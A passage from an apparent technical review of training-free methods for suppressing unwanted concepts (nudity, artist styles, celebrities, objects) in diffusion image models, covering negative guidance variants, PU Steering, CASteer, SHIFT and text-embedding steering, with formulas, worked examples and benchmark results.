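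This method still lets many unwanted images through, and its stronger settings reduce the quality of ordinary images. Kil and colleagues tested its four presets on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 151 prompts from P4D, a collection of prompts optimised to get nudity past safeguards. The share of acceptable images was 25.2% both with no safeguard and with the weakest preset, and rose to 32.5%, 58.9% and 67.5% with the stronger presets. From the weakest preset to the strongest, the FID on everyday captions (lower is better) rose from 11.1 to 18.5. On Ring-A-Bell, another set of adversarial prompts, only 21.5% of images were acceptable with the weakest preset, compared with 45.6% with no safeguard.

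The factor γ is a rule of thumb. Dynamic Negative Guidance, which Koulischer and colleagues published in 2025, replaces it with a quantity from probability theory. If the aim is to sample images without the concept, the sampler should climb log p(x) + log(1 − p(c | x)), and working out the gradient gives

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, t) − α · [p(c | xₜ) / (1 − p(c | xₜ))] · (ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t))

The direction is the same as in sign-flipped guidance, but it is multiplied by the odds of the concept. When p(c | xₜ) is 0.01, the factor is about 0.01, so guidance barely changes an image that is unlikely to contain the concept. At 0.5 the factor is 1, and at 0.9 it is 9.

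The sampler doesn't know p(c | xₜ), so it keeps a running estimate. After each step it checks whether the new image landed closer to where the model would have gone with the concept in the prompt, or to where it would have gone without:

log p(c | xₜ₋₁) = log p(c | xₜ) − (‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_c‖² − ‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖²) / 2σₜ²

The two destinations are μ_c and μ, and σₜ² is the variance of the noise in that step. If the step landed closer to μ_c and the last term is −0.5, the estimate is multiplied by e^0.5, or 1.65, and rises from 0.2 to 0.33.

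On the toy problem this did much better than the plain sign flip. At α = 1 the distance fell to 1.6, close to the 1.5 of an oracle that samples with the exact gradient for the wanted clusters. The leak was still 0.052, compared with 0.012 for the oracle, which has some leak because the clusters overlap. The running estimate is exact only for infinitely many steps, and Takagi and Sugiyama reduced the leak to 0.020 by increasing the number of steps from 100 to 2,000. On Stable Diffusion the estimate seems to be badly scaled. In theory α should be 1, but they tried values from 100 to 300 and got the best image quality at 200.

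### Subtracting only what the prompt doesn't share

All of these methods subtract the whole difference that the negative prompt makes. But "easel" and "an artist's studio" have a lot in common, and some of what gets subtracted is the studio. Ko and colleagues deal with this inside the attention layers of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. In each layer, every image patch collects a vector Z⁺ from the tokens of the user's prompt. They compute a second vector Z⁻, which the same patch would collect from the tokens of the negative prompt, remove the part of Z⁻ that points along Z⁺, and subtract the rest:

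Ẑ = Z⁺ − α [Z⁻ − proj(Z⁻ onto Z⁺)]

Suppose Z⁺ = (2, 0), Z⁻ = (1, 1) and α = 2. Subtracting αZ⁻ from Z⁺ gives (0, −2), which removes the content of the user's prompt. The projection of Z⁻ onto Z⁺ is (1, 0), so the remainder is (0, 1). Subtracting α times this remainder instead gives (2, −2), which keeps the first component at full size. In the paper's comparison, images generated without the projection broke down into noise before the unwanted concept was gone.

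The negative branch has to process the same image as the main branch, so it uses the main branch's image features. When Ko and colleagues used the negative branch's own image features instead, the subtraction left distortions shaped like handbags and lampposts.

To test the method they built a benchmark of 200 scenarios, each of which pairs a prompt with something that FLUX.1-dev tends to add unasked. The prompt "a bathroom", for instance, usually produces a bathtub. About half of the scenarios came from a language model and the rest from captions of real photographs, and a scenario qualified only if the extra item appeared in at least two of four images. They fall into six categories:

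- things associated with a place or scene
- things associated with an event or action
- objects that usually accompany another object
- the dominant subtype of a broader category
- components of an object
- things associated with an occupation or role

A vision-language model judged whether the item was gone, and agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. On FLUX.1-dev the method removed the item at least 15% more often than any earlier method, with similar image quality and match to the prompt. In a study with 111 participants, people ticked every image that both lacked the item and fitted the prompt:

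| Method | Share of images accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Orthogonal negative guidance | 70.8% |
| Generate, then edit with Qwen-Image-Edit | 52.0% |
| Normalized Attention Guidance | 46.2% |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 36.4% |
| Generate, then edit with FLUX Kontext | 36.4% |

The method was weakest on places and events, where the unwanted item is often hard to separate from the whole scene. The benchmark also covers only things not requested in the prompt, which favors the projection. If a prompt requests the unwanted concept, Z⁺ already points partly along it, and the projection preserves the part that should be removed. The method is therefore well suited to removing an unrequested object such as a bathtub, but its use as a safety filter is doubtful when users are trying to get around it.

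### Pushing away from reference images

A prompt is no help when the unwanted content has no name, as with a particular copyrighted picture or a photograph that the model has memorised. The Safe Denoiser, which Kim and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a set of N reference images r₁, …, r_N and changes the denoised estimate:

x̂_safe = x̂₀ + α q̄ (x̂₀ − r̄)

For each reference image rᵢ, qᵢ is the probability density of obtaining the current noisy image xₜ by adding noise to rᵢ. The average of these densities is q̄, and r̄ is the average of the references weighted by them. The bracket points away from the references that xₜ most resembles, and q̄ makes the push strong when xₜ is near them and negligible elsewhere.

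This calculation uses no images without the concept, so the push doesn't take into account where it sends the image. For example, if an image were a single number, with references at 2 and 6 whose densities were 0.4 and 0.1, the weighted average r̄ of the references would be 2.8. An estimate of 3 is above this average, so it would move upwards, away from the reference at 2 and towards the one at 6.

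Takagi and Sugiyama gave the Safe Denoiser 200 reference images for each CIFAR-10 class it had to avoid. At a strength of α = 0.3, aeroplanes made up 4.8% of its output, compared with 10% of the dataset, and the FID was 20.8. At α = 0.5, the share fell to 3.0%, but the FID more than doubled to 46.0. The best strength and the steps at which to apply it vary by concept, so each new set of references needs its own tuning.

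Kil and colleagues use example images more cautiously. Their method, example-based spatial guidance, starts from a pack of entries for a broad concept such as violence, which they sort into families such as blood and weapons. An entry has an unsafe phrase, a safe replacement ("naked body" and "clothed person") and an example image. Sampling then goes as follows:

1. At each step, compare the change that the user's prompt makes to the noise prediction with the change that the unsafe concept makes. Once the cosine between them passes a threshold, switch the guidance on for the rest of the run.
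2. Use the attention maps to find the parts of the picture that respond to each family's phrases or example images, and assign each location to the family with the strongest response.
3. In those parts only, add a multiple of ε(safe phrase) − ε(unsafe phrase) to the prediction.

The safe phrase gives the guidance a target as well as something to avoid. The example images are optional because they only help locate the problem and are not part of the direction itself. Across seven kinds of harmful content, the share of acceptable images averaged 73.6% with the full pack and 65.0% without example images. The examples made the most difference for self-harm (58.3% with them, 35.0% without) and violence (88.3% and 71.7%), and made no difference for sexual content. Each category had only 60 prompts, though, so one generated image changes a category's result by 1.7 percentage points.

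Kil and colleagues had a vision-language model classify images as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant. The last category includes images that have collapsed into noise, which ordinary safety classifiers tend to label safe. The table shows the share of images rated safe or partly unsafe for three sets of adversarial nudity prompts, along with the FID on everyday captions. SAFREE edits the prompt's embedding.

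| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 45.6% | 35.9% | 25.2% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest preset | 57.0% | 49.0% | 67.5% | 18.46 |
| SAFREE | 83.5% | 75.4% | 70.9% | 8.96 |
| SAFREE with Safe Denoiser | 81.0% | 73.5% | 70.9% | 7.44 |
| Example-based spatial guidance | 96.2% | 84.2% | 97.4% | 6.31 |

Adding the Safe Denoiser's reference images to SAFREE did not improve results on these three sets, but it raised the average over the seven kinds of harmful content from 54.5% to 57.6%. For nudity at least, a few well-chosen pairs of phrases worked better than a collection of unwanted images. The rating is fairly lenient because it counts partly unsafe images as acceptable. A model assigned the ratings, which matched human ratings 83% of the time overall and 70% for harassment.

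### Replacing the negative set with unlabelled images

PU Steering, the method that Takagi and Sugiyama propose, begins by writing down the distribution that it is supposed to sample from:

p_target(x) ∝ p(x) (1 − p(c | x))^λ

At λ = 0 this is the model's ordinary output. At λ = 1 it is exactly the distribution of images without the concept, and larger values further reduce the share of ambiguous images. The two images from before, with a 1% and a 0.1% chance of showing the concept, get factors of 0.990 and 0.999 at λ = 1, so the weighting barely favors one over the other.

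The formula needs p(c | x), which is what a classifier estimates, and training a classifier normally takes both positives and negatives. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning gets round this with some bookkeeping. Let π be the share of the model's ordinary output that shows the concept. That output is a mixture of images with the concept and images without:

p(x) = π p(x | c) + (1 − π) p(x | not c)

Rearranging gives the distribution of the missing negatives:

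(1 − π) p(x | not c) = p(x) − π p(x | c)

A classifier's training loss is a sum of penalties over positives and negatives, so the same substitution works there:

L(f) = π E₊[ℓ(f, 1)] + E_u[ℓ(f, 0)] − π E₊[ℓ(f, 0)]

Here ℓ(f, 1) is the penalty for the classifier's output f when the right answer is "concept", ℓ(f, 0) is the penalty when it is "no concept", and E₊ and E_u are averages over positives and unlabelled images. The middle term treats every unlabelled image as a negative. Some of them show the concept, so the last term subtracts their expected penalty. On average, the result equals the loss a fully labelled set would give.

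### A worked example

Suppose a fifth of the images for some prompt are in Van Gogh's style (π = 0.2). Swirling skies appear in 90% of the Van Gogh images and 26% of all images, and the classifier's only input is the sky.

Out of 1,000 unlabelled images, 260 have a swirling sky. About 200 of the 1,000 are in Van Gogh's style, and 180 of those have a swirling sky. The other 800 images therefore include 80 with swirling skies, a rate of 10%, which can be calculated without labelling any negatives. If an image has a swirling sky, the probability that it is in Van Gogh's style is 180/260, or 0.69. If it doesn't, the probability is 20/740, or 0.03.

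At λ = 2, the images with a swirling sky keep a weight of 260 × (1 − 0.69)², about 24.6, and the others keep 740 × (1 − 0.03)², about 700.5. Swirling skies therefore fall from 26% of the output to 3.4% (24.6/725.1). At λ = 1 they would fall to 10%, their true rate among images in other styles. The drawback of the extra suppression at λ = 2 is that it also removes about two thirds of the swirling skies that had nothing to do with Van Gogh.

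All of this requires knowing π. The estimated probability is π p(x | c) / p(x), so if the guess for π is half the true value, every estimate is half what it should be. The table shows the same calculation for other guesses, with the true value fixed at 0.2.

| Guess for π | Implied rate of swirling skies among negatives | Estimated p(Van Gogh given swirling sky) | Swirling skies in the output at λ = 2 |
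| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 18.9% | 0.35 | 13.4% |
| 0.20 (correct) | 10.0% | 0.69 | 3.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.87 | 0.7% |
| 0.30 | −1.4% | 1.04 | undefined |

If the guess for π is too low, much of the style remains, and if it is slightly too high, nearly all swirling skies disappear. A guess of 0.30 is impossible because it implies 270 Van Gogh skies when there are only 260 swirling skies in total. The classifier would have to output 270/260, or 1.04, for a swirling sky. A real classifier can't do that, but with the usual logistic loss, L(f) then falls without limit as the classifier becomes more certain about swirling skies. The data limit π to at most 0.26/0.9, or about 0.29, but don't determine its value.

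Takagi and Sugiyama assume that π is known or can be estimated from domain knowledge. They didn't test how much its value matters by varying it alone, and their own settings are rough. In the toy problem the true share is 0.25, but they gave the classifier a value that started at 0.15 and fell to about 0.02 by the end of sampling. Presumably few samples still belong to the unwanted clusters by then, although the weights described below are meant to correct for that. On Stable Diffusion they used 0.15 and had no true value to compare it with.

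### Training the classifier during sampling

PU Steering generates a batch of images together, called particles, and the half-finished particles serve as the unlabelled data. One step goes like this:

1. Move every particle with an existing method, such as the Safe Denoiser or Safe Latent Diffusion.
2. For each particle, compute the ratio r between the probability of that move under the ordinary model and its probability under the guided one. Multiply the particle's first weight, u, by r.
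3. Retrain the classifier f for a few iterations on the positives and the particles, counting each particle in proportion to u.
4. Multiply the particle's second weight, w, by r and by (1 − f_new)^λ_new / (1 − f_old)^λ_old.
5. If a few particles hold most of the total w, draw a new batch in proportion to w, so that good particles are duplicated and bad ones disappear.

The particles need two weights, u and w. The PU formula requires particles that represent the model's ordinary output, but the guidance has already moved them away from the concept, so u corrects for that shift. If the guided sampler makes some move three times as often as the ordinary model would, r is 1/3, and u cancels the excess. The weight w makes the same particles represent the target distribution. The exponent λ grows from zero to its final value during sampling. When all the ratios in step 4 are multiplied together,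 everything cancels except the last classifier, so errors made early on, when the images are mostly noise, don't change the target.

The positive examples can be reference images, which the sampler noises and denoises to match the particles. If there is only a prompt, the sampler computes what the current particles' denoised estimates would be with the concept added to the prompt.

Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the output converges to the target distribution as the numbers of particles and references go to infinity. They assume, among other things, that π is correct and that the classifier is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

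For CIFAR-10, the classifier is linear and takes the average activation at the U-Net's narrowest layer as input, so its weights form a concept direction in h-space. The sampler uses this direction to score particles and select which ones to copy, but never adds it to the activations.

### Results and cost

On the toy problem, PU Steering with 1,024 particles reached a leak of 0.012, the same as the oracle, and a distance of 1.8 from the correct distribution. Dynamic Negative Guidance came slightly closer, at 1.6, but leaked four times as much. The PU classifier ranked points very well by how likely they were to be unwanted, but its gradients were only weakly aligned with the true ones (a cosine of about 0.17, or roughly 80 degrees), so the weighting and resampling probably account for most of the method's performance.

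The CIFAR-10 experiments used the Safe Denoiser to move the particles and added the classifier and resampling. They used batches of 128 and the same 200 references per class. The table gives the share of images that still show the avoided class, followed by the FID.

| Avoided class | Safe Denoiser, α = 0.3 | Safe Denoiser, α = 0.5 | PU Steering, α = 0.3, λ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plane | 4.78%, 20.75 | 2.95%, 45.96 | 3.50%, 24.65 |
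| Cat | 7.16%, 20.63 | 6.10%, 44.53 | 5.66%, 24.95 |
| Frog | 2.55%, 41.53 | 0.87%, 93.59 | 1.96%, 49.25 |
| Ship | 3.63%, 23.68 | 1.76%, 55.77 | 2.52%, 27.44 |

PU Steering gets part of the benefit of stronger guidance with much less damage to image quality, though its FID is still 4 to 8 points worse than the Safe Denoiser's at the same α. Raising λ doesn't always help. When the task was to avoid planes, cars, ships and trucks together, the share of vehicles fell from 27.6% with the Safe Denoiser to 19.9% with PU Steering at λ = 1. At λ = 2 it was 20.9%, and the standard deviation between batches had tripled to 18 points.

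The convergence proof doesn't cover these image results. With only 128 particles, the ratio r varied so much that Takagi and Sugiyama set it to 1 in the weight w. They also dropped the PU loss on CIFAR-10 and treated the particles as negatives, reasoning that resampling soon removes most of those that show the concept. The CIFAR-10 experiment therefore tests the resampling but gives little evidence about whether unlabelled images can stand in for negatives.

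The Stable Diffusion experiment still used the PU loss, with r again set to 1. The prompt was "a painting of a cafe terrace at night under a starry sky", which often produces images that look like Van Gogh's work. The positives were generated from the same prompt with "in the style of Van Gogh" added, so the test used no reference images. A separate detector estimated the probability that each image was in Van Gogh's style. The FID compares the output with the quarter of 8,192 ordinary images that the detector rated least like Van Gogh.

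| Method | Average style probability | FID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No avoidance | 0.409 | 60.98 |
| Sign-flipped guidance, best FID | 0.224 | 82.75 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, best FID | 0.303 | 44.88 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, best FID | 0.317 | 41.82 |
| PU Steering, 64 particles | 0.276 | 33.46 |
| PU Steering, 128 particles | 0.235 | 28.10 |
| Ordinary images filtered by the detector | 0.238 | 18.52 |

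Sign-flipped guidance removed the style but also much of the scene, leaving washed-out colours and distortions. PU Steering kept the café and produced images in a variety of painting styles. However, the comparison covers only one style and one prompt, and the style score and the selection of reference images both depend on the same detector, so the two columns aren't independent. As the last row shows, a user with a good detector could also skip steering, generate four times as many images as needed and keep the best quarter.

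Takagi and Sugiyama ran the image experiments on a single Nvidia GH200 data-centre processor and report no run times. The classifier adds little computation, and on Stable Diffusion it reuses predictions that Safe Latent Diffusion computes anyway. Generating a full batch takes about three network passes per image at each step, compared with two for ordinary guidance. But the method can't work on one image at a time, so a user who wants a single picture has to generate all 128. Over 50 steps, that takes about 19,200 passes instead of the 100 needed with ordinary guidance. The batch is also less varied than its size suggests, because resampling makes copies. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, the 128 final images descended from an average of 56 starting points.

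## Computing a direction from prompts instead of images

If a model takes prompts, pairs of short phrases can isolate a concept as labelled images do. One pair might be "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". The model runs on both prompts from the same seed, and the direction is the difference between their activations, averaged over pairs covering many subjects. This is the same difference of means that would be computed from two sets of images.

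Like the posed expressions in BU3DFE, prompt pairs show every subject once with the concept and once without. Subtracting one from the other cancels the subject without a second set of labels. The difference is the effect of the extra words inside the model, which is usually the concept plus whatever the model associates with it. Prompt pairs also remove the need to collect harmful images.

### From prompt templates to vectors

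CASteer uses simple templates. For characters and styles, Gaintseva and colleagues take the names of ImageNet classes and add the concept, which gives pairs like "junco" and "junco, with Snoopy", or "mud turtle" and "mud turtle, Van Gogh style". For nudity and other concepts that involve people, they combine 15 subjects with 14 settings into 210 pairs, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". A character gets 50 pairs. They then compute the directions in four steps:

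1. Generate an image from each prompt of a pair, with the same seed. At every denoising step and in every cross-attention layer, save the vectors that the layer adds to the image patches.
2. Average these vectors over all patches of the image.
3. For each layer and step, average over the prompts with the concept, average over the prompts without it, and subtract.
4. Scale the difference to length 1.

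Averaging over patches means that nobody has to mark where Snoopy is. If Snoopy fills a tenth of the picture and nothing else changes, the difference is a tenth as long as if he filled all of it, but it has the same direction, and step 4 restores its length. The average also includes any changes that the added words make to the background.

Gaintseva and colleagues compute a separate vector for each layer and step of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The newer models SDXL and SANA have distilled versions that can make an image in one step. For these two models, they record one vector per layer from the distilled version and use it at every step of the full model. Processing one prompt pair takes 8 seconds on SDXL's distilled version with a V100 graphics card, so the full set of pairs takes about 7 minutes for Snoopy and 28 minutes for nudity.

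### Subtracting only where the concept is present

During generation, CASteer changes each patch's cross-attention output h by a different amount:

h' = h − β max(⟨v, h⟩, 0) v

Since v has length 1, the inner product ⟨v, h⟩ measures how far h extends along the concept direction. Gaintseva and colleagues treat this as the amount of the concept in that patch and subtract β times that amount.

Suppose v = (1, 0) and a patch has h = (3, 4), so it contains 3 units of the concept. Setting β = 1 gives (0, 4), and setting β = 2, the value used in the main experiments, gives (−3, 4). This last vector has the same length as h, 5, and the same second component, but it points away from the concept as strongly as h points towards it.

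A patch with h = (−3, 4) has none of the concept, so the max in the formula sets the subtraction to zero. Without the max, β = 2 would turn h into (3, 4), which adds the concept. The max matters most at high strengths. In a test that steered SANA away from nudity, a detector found 9 exposed body parts at β = 2 and 21 at β = 4 without the max, and 2 at both settings with it.

Scaling the subtraction to the amount of the concept measured in each patch also works much better than subtracting a fixed amount everywhere. Unsteered Snoopy images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 have a CLIP score of 78.5 for "Snoopy". Subtracting 2v from every patch reduced this only to 72.7, while CASteer without the max reduced it to 45.8. The fixed subtraction also damaged images of Mickey Mouse more than CASteer did.

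Without the max, the edit is a matrix multiplication, and on SDXL and SANA it can be merged into the layer's own weights. Merging adds no computation per image, but makes the method a weight edit rather than steering.

### CASteer on characters, styles and nudity

To test how well steering removes nudity, Gaintseva and colleagues generated images from I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and used the detector NudeNet to count exposed body parts, including feet, bellies and armpits. Steering Stable Diffusion v1.4 reduced the count from 646 to 7, while the best earlier method reduced it to 18. Steering also largely preserved the quality of everyday images. On MS-COCO captions, the FID was 13.0 with steering and 14.0 without, and the CLIP score was 31.1 with steering and 31.3 without.

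Vaguer concepts were harder to suppress. Averaging seven vectors into one to suppress seven kinds of harmful content at once cut the share of images that automatic detectors flagged from 48.9% to 25.6%, compared with 27.0% for the best earlier method. For hate, about two thirds of the flagged images remained.

The style tests used GPT-4o to judge whether an image was in a given artist's style. When the diffusion model was steered away from Van Gogh, GPT-4o recognised his style in 25% of the images generated from prompts for it, down from 95%. Its recognition rate for four other famous artists fell from 95% to 86%. Steering away from the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan reduced recognition of that style from 80% to 5% and left the rates for other modern artists almost unchanged.

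CASteer's advantage is less clear for characters. It reduced the Snoopy score to 48.5, but DoCo, which fine-tunes the model, reached 49.1 and changed other characters much less. The FID between Mickey Mouse images before and after the edit was 31 for DoCo and 90 for CASteer.

Using more than 50 pairs seems to make little difference. Gaintseva and colleagues computed Snoopy vectors from different numbers of pairs, three times for each number, with non-overlapping prompts and different seeds. From 50 pairs upwards, both the erasure and the effect on other images stayed about the same. They ran this test only for Snoopy, so it doesn't show whether the nudity vector needs its 210 pairs.

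Removing styles and characters also requires steering different layers. Steering only the last 36 layers of SDXL removed Van Gogh's style completely, as judged by GPT-4o, and changed other artists' images less than steering every layer. Steering only those layers removed Snoopy less effectively, with a CLIP score of 57.2 compared with 48.7 for steering every layer.

### A vector for every text token

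In FLUX, SHIFT edits the text stream and computes a separate direction for each token position. A prompt fills 512 positions, and each position has an activation of 3,072 numbers in each of the 19 blocks with separate text and image streams. For each position, Konovalova and colleagues average the activation difference over all prompt pairs and scale the result to length 1. They use 20 pairs for an object or style and 135 for nudity, with templates much like CASteer's.

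Matching tokens by position worked better than using a single vector for all tokens, even though the added word comes third in one prompt and sixth in another. The comparison used a variant of SHIFT that edits the attention output. The per-token vectors cut the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while the averaged vector cut it only to 22.8. (These scores are on a smaller scale than CASteer's.) However, the per-token vectors also changed images of other characters somewhat more. They may work well because attention spreads a word's meaning over the whole prompt, so most positions carry some trace of the concept.

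SHIFT also adjusts its strength to the prompt:

α = γ · c · min(p / (1 − p), 20)

The base strength γ is fixed. The factor c is the cosine between the CLIP text embeddings of the prompt and the concept's name, clipped to the range 0 to 0.15. A linear classifier fitted to the activations from the same prompt pairs estimates p, the probability that the concept is still present. The odds p / (1 − p) play the same role as in Dynamic Negative Guidance. With γ = 225 and p = 0.5, a prompt with c = 0.04 gets a strength of 9, and one with c = 0.15 gets about 34. After the edit, each activation is rescaled to its original length, so only its direction changes.

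Both groups counted exposed body parts on the same I2P prompts with the same detector threshold:

| Method and model | Without steering | With steering | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CASteer, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 646 | 7 | 18 |
| CASteer, SDXL | 282 | 26 | – |
| CASteer, SANA | 91 | 2 | – |
| SHIFT, FLUX.1-schnell | 612 | 105 | 342 |
| SHIFT, FLUX.1-dev | 605 | 152 | 173 |
| SHIFT, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 267 | 29 | – |

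SHIFT leaves more detections, but this doesn't show that it is the weaker method, because the models differ and the strength is adjustable. SHIFT left 52 detections on FLUX.1-schnell at a strength of 35 without the factor c, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 31.6 to 30.8. With the setting in the table, the score fell only to 31.5.

SHIFT did better than CASteer on the seven kinds of harmful content. Each kind has its own vector and its own c, so a prompt about self-harm mostly triggers the vectors close to it. On FLUX.1-schnell, the share of flagged images fell from 40.6% to 14.0%.

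Small details were difficult to remove. At the highest strength that Konovalova and colleagues tried, the share of people wearing glasses fell only from 93% to 52%, and the share smiling from 72% to 47%. Much of the rest of the picture also changed. In a broader test at the same strength, the region outside the glasses, hat or smile had a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.54 from the original, twice the distance at a third of that strength.

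### Why the first denoising step is enough

Timing tests by Konovalova and colleagues help explain why SHIFT can reuse its first-step vectors throughout. FLUX.1-schnell takes four steps, and steering only the first two lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.8, almost the same as steering all four (18.7). Steering only the last two lowered it to 26.5.

The directions recorded at later steps drift away from the first one, but by then the text stream hardly affects the image. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis of the same model in which text features account for 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. So the first-step vector doesn't need to stay accurate through the later steps.

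The recording therefore takes only one pass through the network per prompt, or about 22 seconds for 20 pairs. The full preparation takes 8 minutes, most of it spent fitting classifiers. Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell also worked on FLUX.1-dev, where they left 156 detections, compared with 152 for FLUX.1-dev's own vectors. Konovalova and colleagues showed that 20 pairs can be enough for a character, but they didn't vary the number to see whether more would help.

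### Steering towards a safe concept

A prompt pair can also name a replacement for the unwanted concept, as in example-based spatial guidance. In examples from Gaintseva and colleagues, pairs like "a girl with an apple" and "a girl with a pear" give a vector that turns one fruit into the other.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, built a suppression method on this idea for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They pair "a photo of Taylor Swift" with "a photo of a Caucasian woman" and compute a single vector that points from the first to the second:

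1. Run both prompts and stop at block 10 (of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium), halfway through denoising.
2. In each prompt, add up the activations of the text tokens that differ, here "Taylor Swift" and "a Caucasian woman".
3. Subtract the unwanted sum from the safe one, average over the pairs, and scale the result to a chosen length, 70 for celebrities and 40 for styles.
4. When generating new images, add this vector to every text token in blocks 3 to 10, at every denoising step.

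The main text doesn't state the number of pairs. The choice of blocks comes from a simple experiment that added random noise to one block at a time. Noise in early blocks made the picture unrecognisable, noise in late blocks changed only fine details, and noise in the middle blocks changed the main subject, such as a famous face.

To test where the vector has to be applied, they steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium away from five celebrities. Lower celebrity detector values and higher aesthetic scores are better.

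| Blocks that receive the vector | Celebrity detector | Aesthetic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.602 | 5.62 |
| One early block | 0.395 | 5.53 |
| Several early blocks | 0.322 | 5.27 |
| Several middle blocks | 0.547 | 5.54 |
| Several late blocks | 0.647 | 5.50 |
| Blocks 3 to 10 | 0.020 | 5.52 |

Neither early nor middle blocks are enough alone. A separate vector for each block did no better (0.029) and gave slightly less attractive images.

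The block a vector comes from seems to matter less than Li and colleagues suggest. They write that vectors from late blocks have a negligible effect, but in their measurements these vectors lowered the celebrity score to 0.025, nearly as low as the 0.020 from block 10. The gap was much clearer for styles, where similarity to the original style was 0.402 for late blocks and 0.137 for block 10.

How much the method improves on a negative prompt depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a negative prompt reduced the celebrity score to 0.034, and its images matched everyday captions slightly better. On FLUX.1-dev, the negative prompt only lowered the score from 0.613 to 0.532, while the steering vector lowered it to 0.014. For nudity on the same model, the detector's score fell from 0.359 to 0.023. The test set had 100 prompts per concept, all written by GPT-4o.

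Naming the replacement gives the user more control. In their examples, Monet's style becomes pixel art, photorealism or monochrome depending on the pair. The replacement must be chosen with some care, though. The pair above keeps ethnicity and gender fixed, so the vector mostly represents the person's identity. If the safe prompt were "a photo of a man", the vector would also turn her into a man.

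### Editing only the text embedding

All of these methods work inside the image network. A simpler option is to change only the text embedding, before generation starts. Semantic Surgery, a 2025 method for suppressing concepts, estimates how strongly the prompt's embedding expresses the concept and subtracts a matching amount. A second stage checks whether the concept still appears in the generated image.

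Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, use the text embedding to build sliders, such as one from a neutral face to a broad smile. The user names the concept, and a language model writes a small set of contrasting prompt pairs, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person", and marks the words that express the contrast. The direction is the average embedding of the marked words on one side of the pairs minus the average on the other.

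The language model then picks which words to steer in the user's prompt. If a word already describes the attribute, it picks that word, such as "sad" in "a sad man" when the attribute is a smile. Otherwise it picks the subject, such as "man" in "a man on a bench". Steering unrelated words did nothing or caused unwanted changes.

The remaining problem is the range of the slider, which Ekin and Gandelsman search for automatically:

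1. Take the largest inner product between the direction and the embeddings of the positive prompts as the first guess for the maximum strength. Double it as long as the image stays reasonably close to the original.
2. Generate images at several strengths between zero and the maximum, and measure the perceptual distance between neighbours.
3. Where the largest gap is too wide, insert a new strength in the middle. Otherwise, shift the strengths to even out the gaps.
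4. Repeat, then drop any strengths whose images are too close to the original or too far from it.

Finding the direction therefore takes no images, but calibrating the slider takes quite a few. Ekin and Gandelsman report that the method beats earlier training-free sliders, is comparable to trained ones, and also works on video models.

Gaintseva and colleagues show that, in theory, editing the text embedding is more limited than editing the cross-attention outputs. For small edits, a change δ in the embedding changes the outputs by Gδ, where G is a matrix of derivatives. Editing the outputs directly can produce any change, including ones that no δ produces, so the best possible output edit is at least as good as the best possible embedding edit. This argument doesn't apply to the edits people find by averaging prompt pairs, and a simple embedding edit can still be good enough for a concept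 like a smile.

### Concepts the model doesn't know or can't draw

A prompt pair always gives a vector, even when the text encoder hasn't learned the concept's name. If a user makes up an artist and appends "in the style of" that name, the two recordings will still differ. Scaling the difference to length 1 then makes it look as strong as the vector for Van Gogh. These experiments give little indication of how often this happens, because nearly all the concepts are famous. Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces even the style of Kelly McKernan, probably the least known of them, well enough that GPT-4o recognised it in 80% of the unsteered images.

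The image network may be unable to generate a concept even if the text encoder represents it well. For example, a text encoder trained on large amounts of text may represent the name of a rare bird, while the image network's training data included hardly any pictures of it. SHIFT's vectors are especially poor evidence of whether the image network can generate the concept, since they come from text tokens at the first denoising step, when there is no picture yet. An easy check is to generate a few images from the positive prompts and see whether the concept appears.

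If the model can't draw the concept, somebody who wants to suppress it has little to worry about, but somebody who wants to add it will probably need images, like the photographs that Wang and colleagues used for depth of field.

### Confounds in the wording

Two prompts in a pair can differ in one respect while their images differ in several. For example, adding "rainy" to "a street" may lead the model to add umbrellas and darken the sky. Using prompt pairs with more subjects won't remove this problem, because the umbrellas appear whenever the prompt includes "rainy".

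Gaintseva and colleagues made such associations visible by giving the model a placeholder prompt and replacing all its cross-attention outputs with the concept vectors, so that the vectors alone determined the image. The vector for "hat" came from pairs like "a girl with a hat" and "a girl". Its images showed girls in hats and never a man, although the girl should have cancelled out. The Snoopy vector produced a boy with Snoopy, although its pairs were like "fish with Snoopy" and "fish". Apparently the word "with" suggests a companion. The vectors for "angry" and "happy", which came from a template without "with", produced plain pictures of those emotions.

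A language model that writes the prompts can also introduce confounds. Ekin and Gandelsman show an age slider, computed from pairs such as "a shot of a young woman" and "a shot of an old man", that changes gender along with age. To avoid this, they ask the language model for balanced pairs, and they average over only the words "young" and "old", leaving out "woman" and "man". The bias is easy to fix in prompts because a person can read through the list in a minute, whereas the same bias in a photo collection may go unnoticed.

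The template can have less visible effects on the vectors. Konovalova and colleagues found that their vectors for different harmful categories point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.89. The model may represent violence, hate and sexual content in much the same way. But all the categories use the same 135 prompts with one word added after a comma, so part of the shared direction may reflect the presence of an added word rather than its meaning. The comparison can't separate these explanations because its only harmless concept, Snoopy, uses a different template. Vectors for harmless words in the same template, such as "a girl on a beach, sunshine", would show how much of the similarity comes from adding a word.

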